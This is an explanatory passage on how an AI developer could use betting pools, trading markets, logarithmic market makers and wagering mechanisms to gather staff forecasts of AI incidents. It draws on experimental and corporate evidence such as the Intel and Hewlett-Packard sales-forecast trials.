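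If the ticket price rises, the organiser also has to count tickets rather than tokens. A thousand tokens buy 1,000 tickets at the opening price of one token, but only 500 at a price of two. The prize is awarded by ticket, so a participant deciding where to put the next token compares the number of tickets on each outcome. Axelrod and colleagues therefore read each letter's share of all tickets as its probability. The share of tokens would overstate the probability of any outcome whose tickets people bought late.

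A second round is easier to arrange at a developer than in a laboratory, because nobody will know the outcome for months. The organiser could publish the final totals on Friday, then give each participant another 100 tokens on Monday and offer a separate prize. The organiser should keep the prices from both rounds, because safety staff who see 90% of tickets on "no incident" may move towards that figure for reasons unrelated to the evidence. This was less of a risk with the students, who were betting on letters and had no manager with a preferred answer.

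Asking people to write down their probabilities may also help. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer had groups of eight people with private signals bet in turn. In one version, the bettors only bet. In another, eight observers also estimated the chances of each outcome and earned money for accuracy. In a third, the bettors made these paid estimates themselves, and the pool's prices came closest to the true probabilities. Paying for accuracy reintroduces the direct scoring that a token exercise is supposed to avoid, so a developer might ask for private estimates without scoring them. This assumes that the benefit came from making the estimates rather than from being paid for accuracy, and the experiment combined the two.

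### Unlikely outcomes

For a developer worried about serious incidents, the low prices matter most. The letters that the students considered least likely won less often than their prices implied, at least the first time they bet:

| Rank by price | Average price, 90 first or only rounds | Won | Average price, 42 repeats | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62.8% | 67.8% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| 2nd | 17.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
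| 3rd | 9.5% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 4th | 5.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 5th | 3.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 6th | 2.1% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

In the first or only rounds, the three least likely letters had a combined price of 10.4% but won only 3.3% of the time. This is the long-shot bias familiar from racetracks, which Plott and colleagues had also found in their experiments. In the repeats, Axelrod and colleagues found no statistically significant bias at any rank.

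One explanation for the bias is that people give small probabilities too much weight. If that were right, changing the rules of the pool might not help much. Axelrod and colleagues favour the explanation that some tickets are left over from earlier in the betting. A student who holds one B signal may sensibly buy B in the first ten seconds, when few people have bet and B looks cheap. A minute later the running total makes A the obvious favourite, but the B ticket stays in the pool and keeps B's price up. When the betting is repeated, everyone starts with the first round's final prices, so they have less reason to buy B.

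The results fit this explanation, which would be good news for organisers if true. But Axelrod and colleagues go too far when they write that the experiments resolve the debate. A repeat can remove leftover tickets, but it also gives people a second look at the same problem, which might reduce a psychological bias too. Some bias may also have remained. In the repeats, the bottom three letters had a combined price of 6.0%, so they should have won two or three times in 42 rounds, but they never won. If the prices were exactly right, that would happen only about 7% of the time.

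Zero wins in 42 rounds cannot confirm that a price near 1% is correct. The least likely letter had an average price of 1.3% in the repeats. If that was its real chance, it would go without a win in 42 rounds about 58% of the time. If its real chance was 0.1%, it would do so 96% of the time, and even at 5% it would do so 12% of the time. Being 95% confident that the chance is below 1% requires about 300 rounds without a win, or 150 years of exercises for a developer that holds two a year.

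A pool can also give a high probability to the wrong outcome. Axelrod and colleagues report that "mirages and bubbles" still happened occasionally, with bets building up on the wrong letter. Herding like Tom's could start a mirage at the developer. Roust and Plott (2005) tested a two-stage pool in *The Design and Testing of Information Aggregation Mechanisms*. It produced fewer mirages than earlier designs, and its predictions were on average closer to what all the available information implied. The design also produced indicators of how reliable a given set of prices was, which would be useful to a developer that may have only one set.

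### Sales forecasts at Intel

The best-known trial of a pool inside a company took place at Intel, which wanted better sales forecasts. Gillen, Plott and Shum (2014), in *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, report that the pool's forecasts were very accurate at short horizons and beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time. They add in the published version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), that the forecasts were especially good for direct sales channels.

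Two equally good methods would each win half the time, so beating the official forecast 59% of the time is a modest advantage. In 100 independent comparisons, a method with no advantage would win 59 or more about 4% of the time. Sales forecasts for neighbouring months aren't independent, so luck would produce such a result somewhat more often than that. The win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning forecasts were.

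Jay Hopman of Intel gave some idea of the margin in a May 2007 article that appears to be an early account of the same programme. According to the extracts in Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*, Intel had been running pilots for about 18 months, and the new forecasts were at least as good as the official ones, with up to 20% less error. In the longest series, six of eight forecasts were within 2.7% of actual sales. But the official forecasts were already wrong by only a few percent. Cutting a 3% error by a fifth would bring it to 2.4%, which may be worth a lot to a company with large inventories of chips but isn't a large gain in knowledge.

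Hopman also acknowledged that the two sets of forecasts weren't independent. The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment whether either group could see the other's numbers. If the participants started from the official forecast and adjusted it slightly, most of the pool's accuracy came from that forecast. If the official forecasters looked at the pool, some of their accuracy came from it, and the comparison understates what the pool contributed.

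Intel promised participants anonymity because it hoped they would be more honest if managers couldn't identify them. It never published a list of participants or winners, but Hopman wrote that "everyone knows who participated and who won." A safety team of twenty is unlikely to keep names secret any better, particularly if somebody wins $500 after a serious incident.

Hopman credited part of the success to feedback, which let participants see how they had done and learn to weigh information better. Sales suit this kind of learning because new figures arrive every month, so a forecaster who was 4% too high finds out quickly. In the invented exercise, participants wait at least nine months for a ruling, which will usually be "no incident" and will teach them very little about whether the chance of a serious one was 0.5% or 5%. Intel's results are encouraging evidence that employees will take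 part in a pool and bring useful knowledge to it. They are much weaker evidence that a price of 2% would be accurate, since a sales forecast can be excellent while its estimates of extreme results are poor.

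## Trading tokens with other participants or a market maker

Trading lets participants react to new evidence throughout the six months, by dealing either with one another or with a program that buys from and sells to everyone. In a pool, nobody can sell a ticket. If Ines buys hers in December and finds a second worrying log in March, the pool's prices stay the same.

For both designs, suppose a claim pays 1 token if its outcome occurs, so a price of 3% is 0.03 tokens. After settlement, the developer pays each participant $1 for every token they hold.

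### Bids and offers

The developer could let its 20 participants trade with one another by giving each of them 50 complete sets and 50 spare tokens. A complete set pays 1 token whatever happens, so anyone who never trades finishes with 100 tokens. Participants who want to trade post bids to buy claims or offers to sell them, and they trade when somebody accepts. Trades only move claims and tokens between participants, so the developer always pays $2,000 in total.

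Suppose Ines, who gives a serious incident a 10% chance, bids 0.05 tokens each for 50 claims on it. Tom thinks the chance is 2% and sells her all 50 of his for 2.5 tokens. The trade gains Tom 2.5 tokens and loses Ines the same amount if no serious incident happens, but gains Ines 47.5 tokens and loses Tom 47.5 if one does. By their own estimates, Ines gains 2.5 tokens on average and Tom 1.5, so both want the trade. The page now shows 5% as the latest price.

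Tom should perhaps have wondered why Ines was willing to buy at 5%. Ines can win only what he loses, and a colleague who bids more than twice the public baseline may know something he doesn't. According to the no-trade theorem, which Chen and Pennock (2010) discuss in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, nobody trades if everyone is rational and cares only about expected winnings, because each person reasons that a willing partner must know more. Real people do trade, but a safety team has good reason to be wary of a colleague who is keen to buy.

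Leaving an offer open is also risky. Suppose Tom offers claims on a serious incident at 3% and goes to lunch. If the team hears about a data leak at 12:30, somebody will buy them before he gets back. If the news is reassuring, nobody will buy and he gains nothing. *Issues In Information Market Design* uses this argument to explain why people don't bother to make offers unless someone is likely to accept them quickly. With twenty people and three claims, the page might show no offers for days.

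Prices carry little information when participants make few offers. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) compares two questions on the public prediction market Intrade in January 2012. The best bid and offer were 53.3% and 53.9% on Barack Obama's re-election, but 15.1% and 99.0% on whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney. A developer would learn almost nothing about the probability of a serious AI incident from a range as wide as the second.

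A call market reduces the danger of leaving offers open by matching them all at a set time, such as noon every Friday. But the members of a small group may not learn from one another even when they trade together. In *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, Chen and Kwasnica gave the students in each group of five one claim each, a little laboratory money, and a private clue, G or B. The students submitted bids in up to ten rounds, and everyone traded at the average bid. In five sessions, the claim paid 150 if most of the clues were G and 50 otherwise. In theory, the first price reveals the number of Gs, and everyone bids the correct value from then on. But the price was wrong by 41 on average, compared with about 45 if all the students had relied on their own clue and ignored the prices.

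The results were worse in the other six sessions, where the claim paid 150 if the number of Gs was odd. One clue gives no information about whether the number is odd, and the average error was about 52, slightly more than if the price had stayed at 100. A claim on a minor incident has a mild version of this problem, because evidence that agents are misbehaving makes a minor incident more likely but also raises the chance that a serious one will occur and decide the outcome instead.

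### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Hewlett-Packard tried this kind of trading with its employees. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) reports twelve forecasts made between 1996 and 1999, eleven of monthly product sales and one of the company's profit-sharing bonus. For each forecast, Chen and Plott divided the possible results into 8 to 10 ranges and created a claim on each range that paid $1 if the result fell within it. Between 7 and 26 people traded actively in each market.

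Participants received some claims and some cash, because the company didn't want employees to lose their own money. In some markets, they received claims on only every other range, to give them a reason to trade. Most worked in marketing and finance, but Chen and Plott added about five people from the company's research laboratories who knew little about sales. They hoped these traders would increase activity and help make prices consistent by interpreting what others did. Each market ran for about a week and was open at lunchtime and from late afternoon until the next morning, to keep people from trading during working hours.

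Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the twelve. Chen and Plott calculated the market's forecast from average prices in the last half of the trades:

| Product and date of market | Active traders | Error of official forecast | Error of market forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, November 1996 | 26 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| B, January 1997 | 20 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| C, May 1997 | 21 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
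| D, May 1997 | 21 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| B, May 1997 | 21 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| C, June 1997 | 24 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| D, June 1997 | 24 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| E, June 1997 | 24 | 28.3% | 24.9% |

The market was closer in six of the eight cases. Chen and Plott call this "a considerable improvement", which seems generous, since the average error fell only from 22.0% to 19.8% and half of that gain came from product A. A method with no advantage would be closer in at least six of eight cases about 14% of the time. Whether the difference in errors is statistically significant depends on how one treats the highest sales range, which had no upper limit.

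A better argument for the market is that its prices correctly indicated, in all eight cases, whether sales would be above or below the official forecast. The probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 256. The official forecast may also have been harder to beat than it looks. Hanson reports in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) that the official forecasters worked after the markets had closed and knew the prices. Chen and Plott mention only anecdotal evidence that the forecasters had used the prices more than once. However, Hewlett-Packard also used the official forecast to set sales quotas and pay, so it may not have been purely an attempt to predict sales.

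In each of the twelve markets, prices added up to more than $1. Participants could have made a guaranteed profit by selling a complete set, but only by completing eight or more sales while prices were moving. Chen and Plott couldn't explain why the total was always too high rather than sometimes too low, and they had to rescale the prices to get probabilities. A developer could reduce the problem by selling complete sets for 1 token at any time, so that anyone who sees a total of 110% can buy sets and sell the claims separately. Someone would still have to notice the high total and find buyers for all three claims.

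The markets gave participants only partial anonymity. Every bid and trade publicly showed the participant's ID number, so a colleague could follow one person's trades all week. At the developer, someone who knew which day Ines had run her test could probably guess her ID number.

### A program that always trades

A market maker removes the need to find a partner, because its formula sets a price for every claim at all times. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out the formula that became standard. In the form that Chen and Pennock use, q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the numbers of claims that traders hold on each of the three outcomes, and the cost function is

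C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + e^(q₃/b))

A trader who changes the numbers of claims pays the new value of C minus the old one. For a very small purchase, the price of a claim on outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + e^(q₃/b))

The three prices therefore always add up to 100%. The organiser chooses b, and the larger b is, the more claims people have to buy to move the price by the same amount.

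If the counts of claims held on the three outcomes all start at zero, each outcome starts at 33%. With b = 100, participants would then have to spend 281 tokens to bring a serious incident down to the public baseline of 2%, so it is better to start at the baseline. If an outsider would give 90% to no incident, 8% to a minor incident and 2% to a serious one, the organiser can set those prices by starting the counts as if participants already held 381, 139 and 0 claims on them respectively.

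Participants now receive 100 tokens each and no claims. Ines, who thinks the probability of a serious incident is 10%, buys about 169 claims on one for 8.5 tokens, which raises the price to 10%. She stops there because any further claim would cost more than she thinks it is worth. She gains 161 tokens if a serious incident occurs and loses 8.5 otherwise.

A scoring rule would have given her the same result. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is b times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. With b set to 100, raising a forecast for a serious incident from 2% to 10% increases the score by 100 × ln(10/2), or 161, if one occurs, and lowers it by 100 × ln(98/90), or 8.5, if none does. Hanson describes the market maker as a scoring rule that people share in sequence. Each trader gains the score for the prices they leave behind and loses the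 score for the prices they found.

A token exercise with this market maker therefore avoids direct scoring only in that participants don't have to state a probability. Ines can buy five claims without committing to a number, but her payoff is the same as if she had reported 10% and the organiser had scored her against the previous forecast.

Having each trader pay the previous trader's score also limits the organiser's loss. The organiser pays only for the improvement from the first prices to the last, however many people trade. When m outcomes start with equal prices, the maximum loss is b ln m, or 110 tokens for three outcomes and b = 100. Starting the price of a serious incident at 2% raises the maximum to 391 tokens, which the organiser would lose if the incident occurred after its price had risen to nearly 100%. But if the starting prices are right, the expected loss is at most about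 38 tokens, compared with as much as 110 from an equal start.

The logarithmic rule also lets people bet on what they know without changing prices they have no view on. Ines might have no view on whether an incident will happen but believe that any incident would probably be serious. She can buy claims on a serious incident and sell claims on a minor one for the same number of tokens, which leaves the price of "no incident" unchanged. Hanson proved that with three or more outcomes, only logarithmic rules guarantee this.

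Participants still have reasons to trade dishonestly. Someone who trades only once and wants the highest expected winnings does best by moving the price to their own belief. But someone who can trade again might first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then buy at a better price. Bluffing in the pool used up tokens because nobody could take them back. Here, a bluffer can reverse the trade without losing any tokens if nobody else has traded in between.

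Large public platforms have mostly replaced such formulas with order books, in which traders post their own bids and offers (*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, 2026). *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a sensible reason, citing the platform Polymarket: a subsidised market maker is worth its cost only while trading partners are scarce. A market of twenty safety staff is much closer to that situation than a large public platform is. Researchers also still use the formula with equal budgets, as in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), where each AI trader starts with £1,000.

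### Why low prices are cheap to raise and expensive to lower

With b = 100, raising the price of a serious incident from 2% to 5% costs about 3.1 tokens, while lowering it from 5% to 2% costs someone who holds no claims about 92 tokens. The person raising the price buys about 95 claims on a serious incident, at around 3% of what they pay out. The person lowering it has to buy about 95 claims on each of the other two outcomes, and a pair of those costs around 97% of what it pays out. That person makes a profit of about 3.1 tokens if no serious incident occurs and loses all 92 if one does.

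Raising a price from p to r costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), and lowering it from r to p costs b × ln(r/p). With b = 100, one person with 100 tokens can raise a price of 2% to about 64%, but can only cut it to about 0.7%. Handing out 100 complete sets instead of 100 tokens wouldn't help. Someone who sells 95 claims on a serious incident from those sets, lowering the price from 5% to 2%, receives only 3.1 tokens and gives up 95 if the incident occurs.

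This is partly an advantage for a developer that wants to hear from a lone worried expert. Ines needs less than a tenth of her budget to move the price from 2% to 10%. But a colleague who has read nothing can spend 10 tokens on a serious incident, as if buying a lottery ticket, and raise the price from 2% to 11%. Bringing it back down would take 173 tokens, almost two people's budgets. Whoever did so would gain 10 tokens if no serious incident happened and lose all 173 if one did.

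Participants have even less incentive to correct the price when an incident is very unlikely. If the whole team thought that the true chance was 0.1%, pushing the price there from 2% would take 300 tokens and earn a profit of less than 2. Most people would reasonably leave the price alone. It can therefore stay at 2% when nobody believes that figure, and the result will look like long-shot bias even if nobody has misjudged the odds.

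The budget limit also hides differences among optimists. Suppose the starting prices are 90% for no incident, 8% for a minor one and 2% for a serious one. Someone who gives a minor incident 2% and a serious one 0.5% should spend all 100 tokens on "no incident", and so should someone who gives them 1% and 0.01%. Both end up with the same claims, though the first thinks a serious incident is fifty times as likely as the second does. Fortnow and Sami prove that with three or more outcomes, under every smooth scoring rule that meets mild conditions, some people with different beliefs and the same limited budget will make identical trades.

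### Three ways to reduce the imbalance

The simplest change is a larger b. At b = 1,000, one person's 100 tokens can raise a price from 2% to only 11%, so a single careless trade does much less damage. But the same tokens can lower the price only to 1.8%, and moving it from 5% back to 2% still takes about thirty times as many tokens as raising it from 2% to 5%. The organiser's maximum loss also rises to 3,912 tokens, nearly twice the participants' combined budgets.

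*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that with a large b, the market maker's formula keeps prices away from the traders' consensus, while with a small b, prices take more trades to settle. In simulations with ten traders, a larger b gave smaller errors when there was little time to trade, and a smaller b did better after many trades. The paper recommends setting b in proportion to the money that traders are willing to spend.

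*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) shows that under the logarithmic rule, unlike some others, two people with the same beliefs can move prices as far as one person with their combined budget. An organiser can therefore use total budgets to choose b. If five people who spend everything should be able to cut 2% to 0.2%, b has to be about 217. One person could then still raise 2% to 38%. A larger b would limit that person more, but the five could no longer reach 0.2%, so no value of b works well in both directions.

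The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* recommends a larger b for more important questions, because b determines how much the organiser pays for accuracy. With fixed budgets, it is better for the developer to increase the payment per token, say from $1 to $5, because this raises everyone's reward without changing how far 100 tokens move the price.

Position limits address the imbalance more directly if they limit claims rather than tokens. Under the logarithmic rule, buying b claims on an outcome always multiplies its odds by 2.7, and buying b claims on each of the other outcomes divides them by 2.7. If b is 100 and nobody may hold more than 100 claims on any outcome, one person can raise 2% to about 5% or lower it to about 0.7%. Raising it costs 3.4 tokens and lowering it costs 99, but each participant has roughly equal influence in both directions. However, the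 limit stops Ines at 5% although she believes the probability is 10%, and she could get around it by asking a friend to buy the rest for her.

Fortnow and Sami propose a third approach, a scoring rule scaled to each person's budget. Participants state their probabilities and deposit a budget. The official forecast moves a fraction of the way toward each stated probability, and the participant's payoff is multiplied by the same fraction. The fraction is the participant's budget divided by the largest loss any forecast could cause under the full rule, capped at 1. If that loss is 1,000 tokens, a participant with 100 tokens moves the forecast a tenth of the way. Ines, who states 10%, would raise a forecast of 2% to 2.8%, and Tom, who states 2%, would lower a forecast of 10% to 9.2%.

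Under this rule, someone who trades once does best by reporting their belief honestly, even with a small budget and three outcomes. However, both the organiser and Ines's head of department can work out her belief from the size of her move, and the same is true for every other participant. Participants also state probabilities and receive a score for them, which is the direct scoring that the developer wanted to avoid. Later forecasts count for more than earlier ones, unless people learn from the forecasts before theirs. If twenty people each move the forecast a tenth of the way to their own probability, the last person's probability has a weight of 10% in the final figure and the first person's has a weight of 1.4%.

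The table compares the limits when the probabilities start at 90%, 8% and 2%. The scaled version uses a logarithmic rule that keeps every probability at or above 0.1%.

| Rule | Highest price one person can reach from 2% | Lowest price | Organiser's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 100 | 64% | 0.7% | 391 tokens |
| b = 1,000 | 11% | 1.8% | 3,912 tokens |
| b = 100, at most 100 claims per outcome | 5% | 0.7% | 391 tokens |
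| Budget-scaled, each person moves a tenth | 12% | 1.8% | About 566 tokens |

For the invented developer, the limit on claims looks best. It costs nothing extra, and participants can understand it without knowing the formula.

Organizers could also let good forecasters accumulate tokens from one exercise to the next. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) shows that in repeated markets, badly informed traders can do only limited damage, and well-informed traders can expect their budgets to grow until the budgets no longer limit their trades. If incidents are rare, this growth could take decades. Until then, budgets would grow mostly for people who bet on "no incident", including any who ignored the evidence, so it is safer to give everyone a fresh 100 tokens each time.

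### Choosing a design

If the developer needs one forecast before a launch, it should use a pool, which is easier to explain and has a fixed cost. If it wants a price that responds to new evidence between January and June, it should use a market maker with a limit on claims. Trading through bids and offers makes sense only for a much larger group, or for one that can set aside regular hours to trade.

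Anonymity is harder to protect with a market maker than with a pool. The formula lets anyone calculate the size of a trade from the change in price, so a jump from 2% to 10% shows that someone bought 169 claims. The organiser could hide individual trades by processing each day's orders together, but the price would then respond more slowly.

| | Pool | Bids and offers | Market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
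| Group size | About ten or more | Several dozen active traders, and more if there are many claims | Any size, even one person |
| Time needed | About an hour, with everyone taking part at once | Regular trading hours over several days | A few minutes whenever somebody has news |
| Updates | Only through a new round | Yes, as long as people keep making offers | Yes, at any time |
| Anonymity | Good if the page shows only totals, better if it hides them until the close | Poor if offers carry names or ID numbers | Poor for large trades, unless the organiser processes orders in batches |
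| Cost to the organiser | A fixed prize | Fixed budgets | Fixed budgets plus a limited loss |

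## When an allocation shows what a person believes

Suppose Leah, one of the twenty participants, puts 4 of her 100 tokens on a serious incident. Whether this means she gives it a 4% chance depends mostly on how the exercise pays her. Say her probabilities are 88% for no incident, 8% for a minor incident and 4% for a serious one, while the pool's prices are 90%, 8% and 2%. The prize is $1 for every token in the pool.

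### One set of beliefs, several allocations

Start with a pool so large that Leah's tokens don't affect the prices. A ticket on outcome i then wins 1/πᵢ dollars, where πᵢ is the price. Suppose also that Leah has logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of her money adds the same amount of satisfaction. If her probabilities are pᵢ and she places xᵢ tokens on each outcome, she maximizes

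Σ pᵢ ln(xᵢ/πᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln πᵢ

The prices appear only in the last sum, which she can't change. An extra token on outcome i adds satisfaction at the rate pᵢ/xᵢ, so she shifts tokens until that rate is equal for all three outcomes. She puts 88, 8 and 4 tokens on them whatever the prices are, so the organiser can read her beliefs directly from the allocation.

Leah's allocation matches her probabilities only if she treats her winnings as all the money she has. If she also has W dollars in savings, she places 100pᵢ + W(pᵢ − πᵢ) tokens on each outcome i, as long as none of those numbers is negative. With savings of $1,000, she puts 24 tokens on a serious incident instead of 4. With $5,000 or more, she puts all 100 there. Most staff at an AI developer probably have more than $5,000 in savings.

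People with savings that large behave as if they were risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected winnings. Leah should put all her tokens on a serious incident, because it has the highest ratio of belief to price, pᵢ/πᵢ. But a colleague who gives a serious incident a 30% chance would do the same, so the organiser learns only which outcome each person considers most underpriced.

The price loses information too. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, give an example with four risk-neutral bettors who put an event's probability at 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and have $1, $1, $3 and $6 to bet. The price settles at 60%. It would be the same if the most confident bettor believed 99% instead of 80%, because that bettor is already spending the full $6 on "yes".

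Leah would need at least about 120 colleagues with 100 tokens each for her best choice to be putting all her tokens on a serious incident. With only 19 colleagues, and entering last, she does best with the earlier split of 73, 8 and 19 tokens.

| Leah's situation (invented example) | No incident | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, no savings, very large pool | 88 | 8 | 4 |
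| Logarithmic utility, $1,000 in savings, very large pool | 68 | 8 | 24 |
| Risk-neutral, very large pool | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Risk-neutral, last of 20 to enter | 73 | 8 | 19 |

### When everyone shares the same beliefs

Risk-neutral people in a small pool can still allocate tokens in proportion to their beliefs, if they all believe the same thing. Suppose that all twenty give the outcomes 88%, 8% and 4%. If Leah's colleagues have yᵢ tokens on outcome i, her expected share of the prize is

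Σ pᵢ xᵢ/(xᵢ + yᵢ)

An extra token on outcome i raises this at the rate pᵢyᵢ/(xᵢ + yᵢ)². At her best allocation, the rate must be the same for every outcome, or she could gain by moving a token. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone chooses the same allocation and nobody can gain by changing it. Her colleagues then hold 19 times as many tokens on each outcome as she does, so yᵢ = 19xᵢ and the rate becomes

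pᵢ × 19xᵢ/(20xᵢ)² = 19pᵢ/(400xᵢ)

This can be equal across outcomes only if xᵢ is proportional to pᵢ, so everyone places 88, 8 and 4 tokens. The same argument works for two or more participants.

But if all twenty experts share the same beliefs, the organiser has little reason to run a pool, since any one of them could have supplied the answer. When Leah knows something the others don't, she again exaggerates how much her beliefs differ from theirs.

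Peeters and Wolk (2019), in *Elicitation of expectations using Colonel Blotto*, tested how closely people follow this reasoning. Colonel Blotto is a game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. In this version, two players each divided 100 tokens among eleven possible outcomes. Under the proportional rule, they split a prize of 200 points in proportion to their tokens on the outcome that occurred. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the player with more tokens on that outcome got the whole prize.

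Peeters and Wolk prove that under the proportional rule, the only equilibrium is for both players to allocate their tokens in proportion to the true probabilities. Under winner-takes-all, players have to be unpredictable, because an opponent who knew their allocation could beat it narrowly on most outcomes. The number of tokens a player puts on an outcome with a 33% chance should vary evenly between 0 and about 67, so the average matches the true probability but a single allocation could be far from it.

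That result requires every outcome to have a probability below 50%. In the invented exercise, "no incident" has a probability of around 90%. If two participants played for a winner-takes-all prize and both put 100 tokens on "no incident", neither could gain by switching, and the organiser would learn nothing about the other two outcomes.

In the experiment, 240 participants at Maastricht University made allocations in twenty rounds. The outcome depended on when a randomly moving line first crossed a boundary. Half the participants knew the exact probabilities, and the other half had to learn them by watching. For comparison, some participants in each half earned individual payments under a Brier-type scoring rule instead of playing against anyone. After the last round, Peeters and Wolk also paid those who hadn't been told the probabilities to estimate them.

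The table gives average distances on a scale where 0 means two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 means they have no outcome in common. For comparison, Leah's beliefs of 88%, 8% and 4% are 0.18 away from her allocation of 73, 8 and 19 tokens.

| Distance between | Scoring rule | Proportional prize | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation and true probabilities, when participants knew them | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.221 |
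| Allocation and true probabilities, when participants had to learn them | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.313 |
| Allocation and the participant's own estimates | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.332 |

The proportional prize was clearly best when participants knew the probabilities. Peeters and Wolk suggest that the scoring rule penalized small errors too lightly. Out of about 100 points, misplacing one token lowered the expected payoff by 0.02 under the scoring rule and by up to 0.51 under the proportional prize. But a developer's staff don't know the probability of an incident. When participants had to learn the probabilities, the differences over all twenty rounds could have been due to chance, though winner-takes-all did significantly worse than the other two in the last ten.

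The bottom row matters most to an organiser who wants to read individual allocations. Under the proportional prize, people's tokens were further from their own estimates than under the scoring rule. Peeters and Wolk emphasise that this didn't make the forecasts noticeably worse, which is a fair reason to use the pool for a group forecast, but not to read Leah's tokens as her opinion. The pairs also watched the same lines, so the experiment didn't include private information, and private information should pull allocations further from beliefs.

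### Why a prize for the top scorer rewards long shots

A developer might prefer to give the whole $2,000 to the person who finishes with the most tokens, because a single winner is easy to announce. Suppose it does this in a trading design where the prices are 90%, 8% and 2%, and b is so large that one person's trades barely move them. People who tie for first place split the prize.

Tom now thinks both kinds of incident are overpriced. He puts the probability of no incident at 94%, a minor one at 5% and a serious one at 1%. If the developer paid for every token, he would put everything on "no incident". But suppose his 19 colleagues have all done that. If he joins them, he has a 94% chance of winning a twentieth of the prize, which is worth $94 on average. If he instead puts 50 tokens on each kind of incident, he has a 6% chance of winning the whole prize alone, which is worth $120 on average.

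Tom therefore bets everything on the two outcomes he considers overpriced, and the organiser will mistake one of the calmest people on the team for one of the most worried. With different colleagues, he might do better by betting on "no incident". In either case, he is choosing a position that nobody else has, and it may have little to do with what he believes.

Paying the same amount for every token avoids this. If the developer wants a single winner, it can hold a raffle in which every winning ticket is one entry. Someone with 10 of the 40 winning tickets would have a 25% chance of $2,000, which is worth $500 on average, the same as a proportional share. Peeters and Wolk point out that this kind of raffle is theoretically equivalent to their proportional rule. A raffle also makes participants' savings and caution irrelevant, since all they can do is try to improve their odds of winning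 the $2,000. But everybody then acts as if they were risk-neutral, which removes the one case in which tokens matched beliefs regardless of the prices.

### Wagers that make honesty the best policy

Wagering mechanisms change the payoffs so that participants do best by revealing what they believe. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) proposes one that needs no outside money. Each participant states a probability and puts down a wager, and those who forecast badly pay those who forecast well.

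Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, derive it from an ordinary pool on a yes-or-no question. In the pool, the best bet depends on how much other people have placed on each side, which a participant may not know. Multiplying everyone's net winnings by the winners' share of all the tokens removes this dependence, so that people should back the outcome they consider more likely, whatever the others do. That would be honest but useless in the invented exercise, where all twenty would back "no serious incident". The last change is therefore to let people state a probability and to replace "right" or "wrong" with a score based on the Brier rule. A participant's net winnings are then

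wager × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by wager)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Suppose that everyone wagers 100 tokens, Ines states a 10% chance of a serious incident and her 19 colleagues state 2%. If one occurs, Ines gains 14.3 tokens, and otherwise she loses 0.9. Her best statement is her true belief, whatever the others say. She also can't gain by dividing her tokens among several accounts, which matters if colleagues are willing to lend theirs. Lambert and colleagues prove that, apart from versions with smaller stakes, this is the only smooth mechanism that is fair in a specific sense: it treats everyone alike, it pays people more on average the closer they are to the true probability, and nobody can profit from extra accounts or a change of currency.

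Ines, however, has very little at stake. By her own estimate, stating 10% instead of 2% gains her 0.6 tokens on average, so at $1 per token, hiding a serious worry would cost her an average of 61 cents. Raising that to $30 would require tokens worth about $50 each, or $100,000 for the whole exercise. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that people often win and lose far less than their budgets. They also assume that participants don't learn from one another's actions. If participants do learn, a slight bias away from honesty can appear, though it shrinks as each person's share of the total wagers gets smaller.

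No cleverer formula would remove every such drawback. Freeman and Pennock cite a theorem that a wagering mechanism cannot have all four of these properties:

- honest participants never expect to lose
- nobody can do better by lying
- the organiser never loses money
- participants have no further bets that they would all accept

The mechanism of Lambert and colleagues gives up the last property, since Ines and her colleagues still disagree and have most of their tokens left to bet. Market makers that use a scoring-rule formula give up the third because they need a subsidy. Pools give up the incentive to be honest, which Freeman and Pennock think is often a reasonable choice. They study a pool in which people report their probabilities to a program that bets for them. They prove that the incentive to lie disappears as the group grows, and in simulations with forecasts from an online contest,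 people could rarely gain by lying. These results are less reassuring for a team of twenty than for a contest with hundreds of entrants.

The wagering mechanism also reintroduces direct scoring of stated probabilities. A developer willing to collect those probabilities could simply ask experts for them, since 61 cents is unlikely to make their answers more honest.

### Participants with a stake in the decision

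We have assumed so far that participants care only about the prize. Employees may also own shares, want a product they worked on to launch, or think the launch would be reckless. Any loss from misplacing tokens is small compared with those interests.

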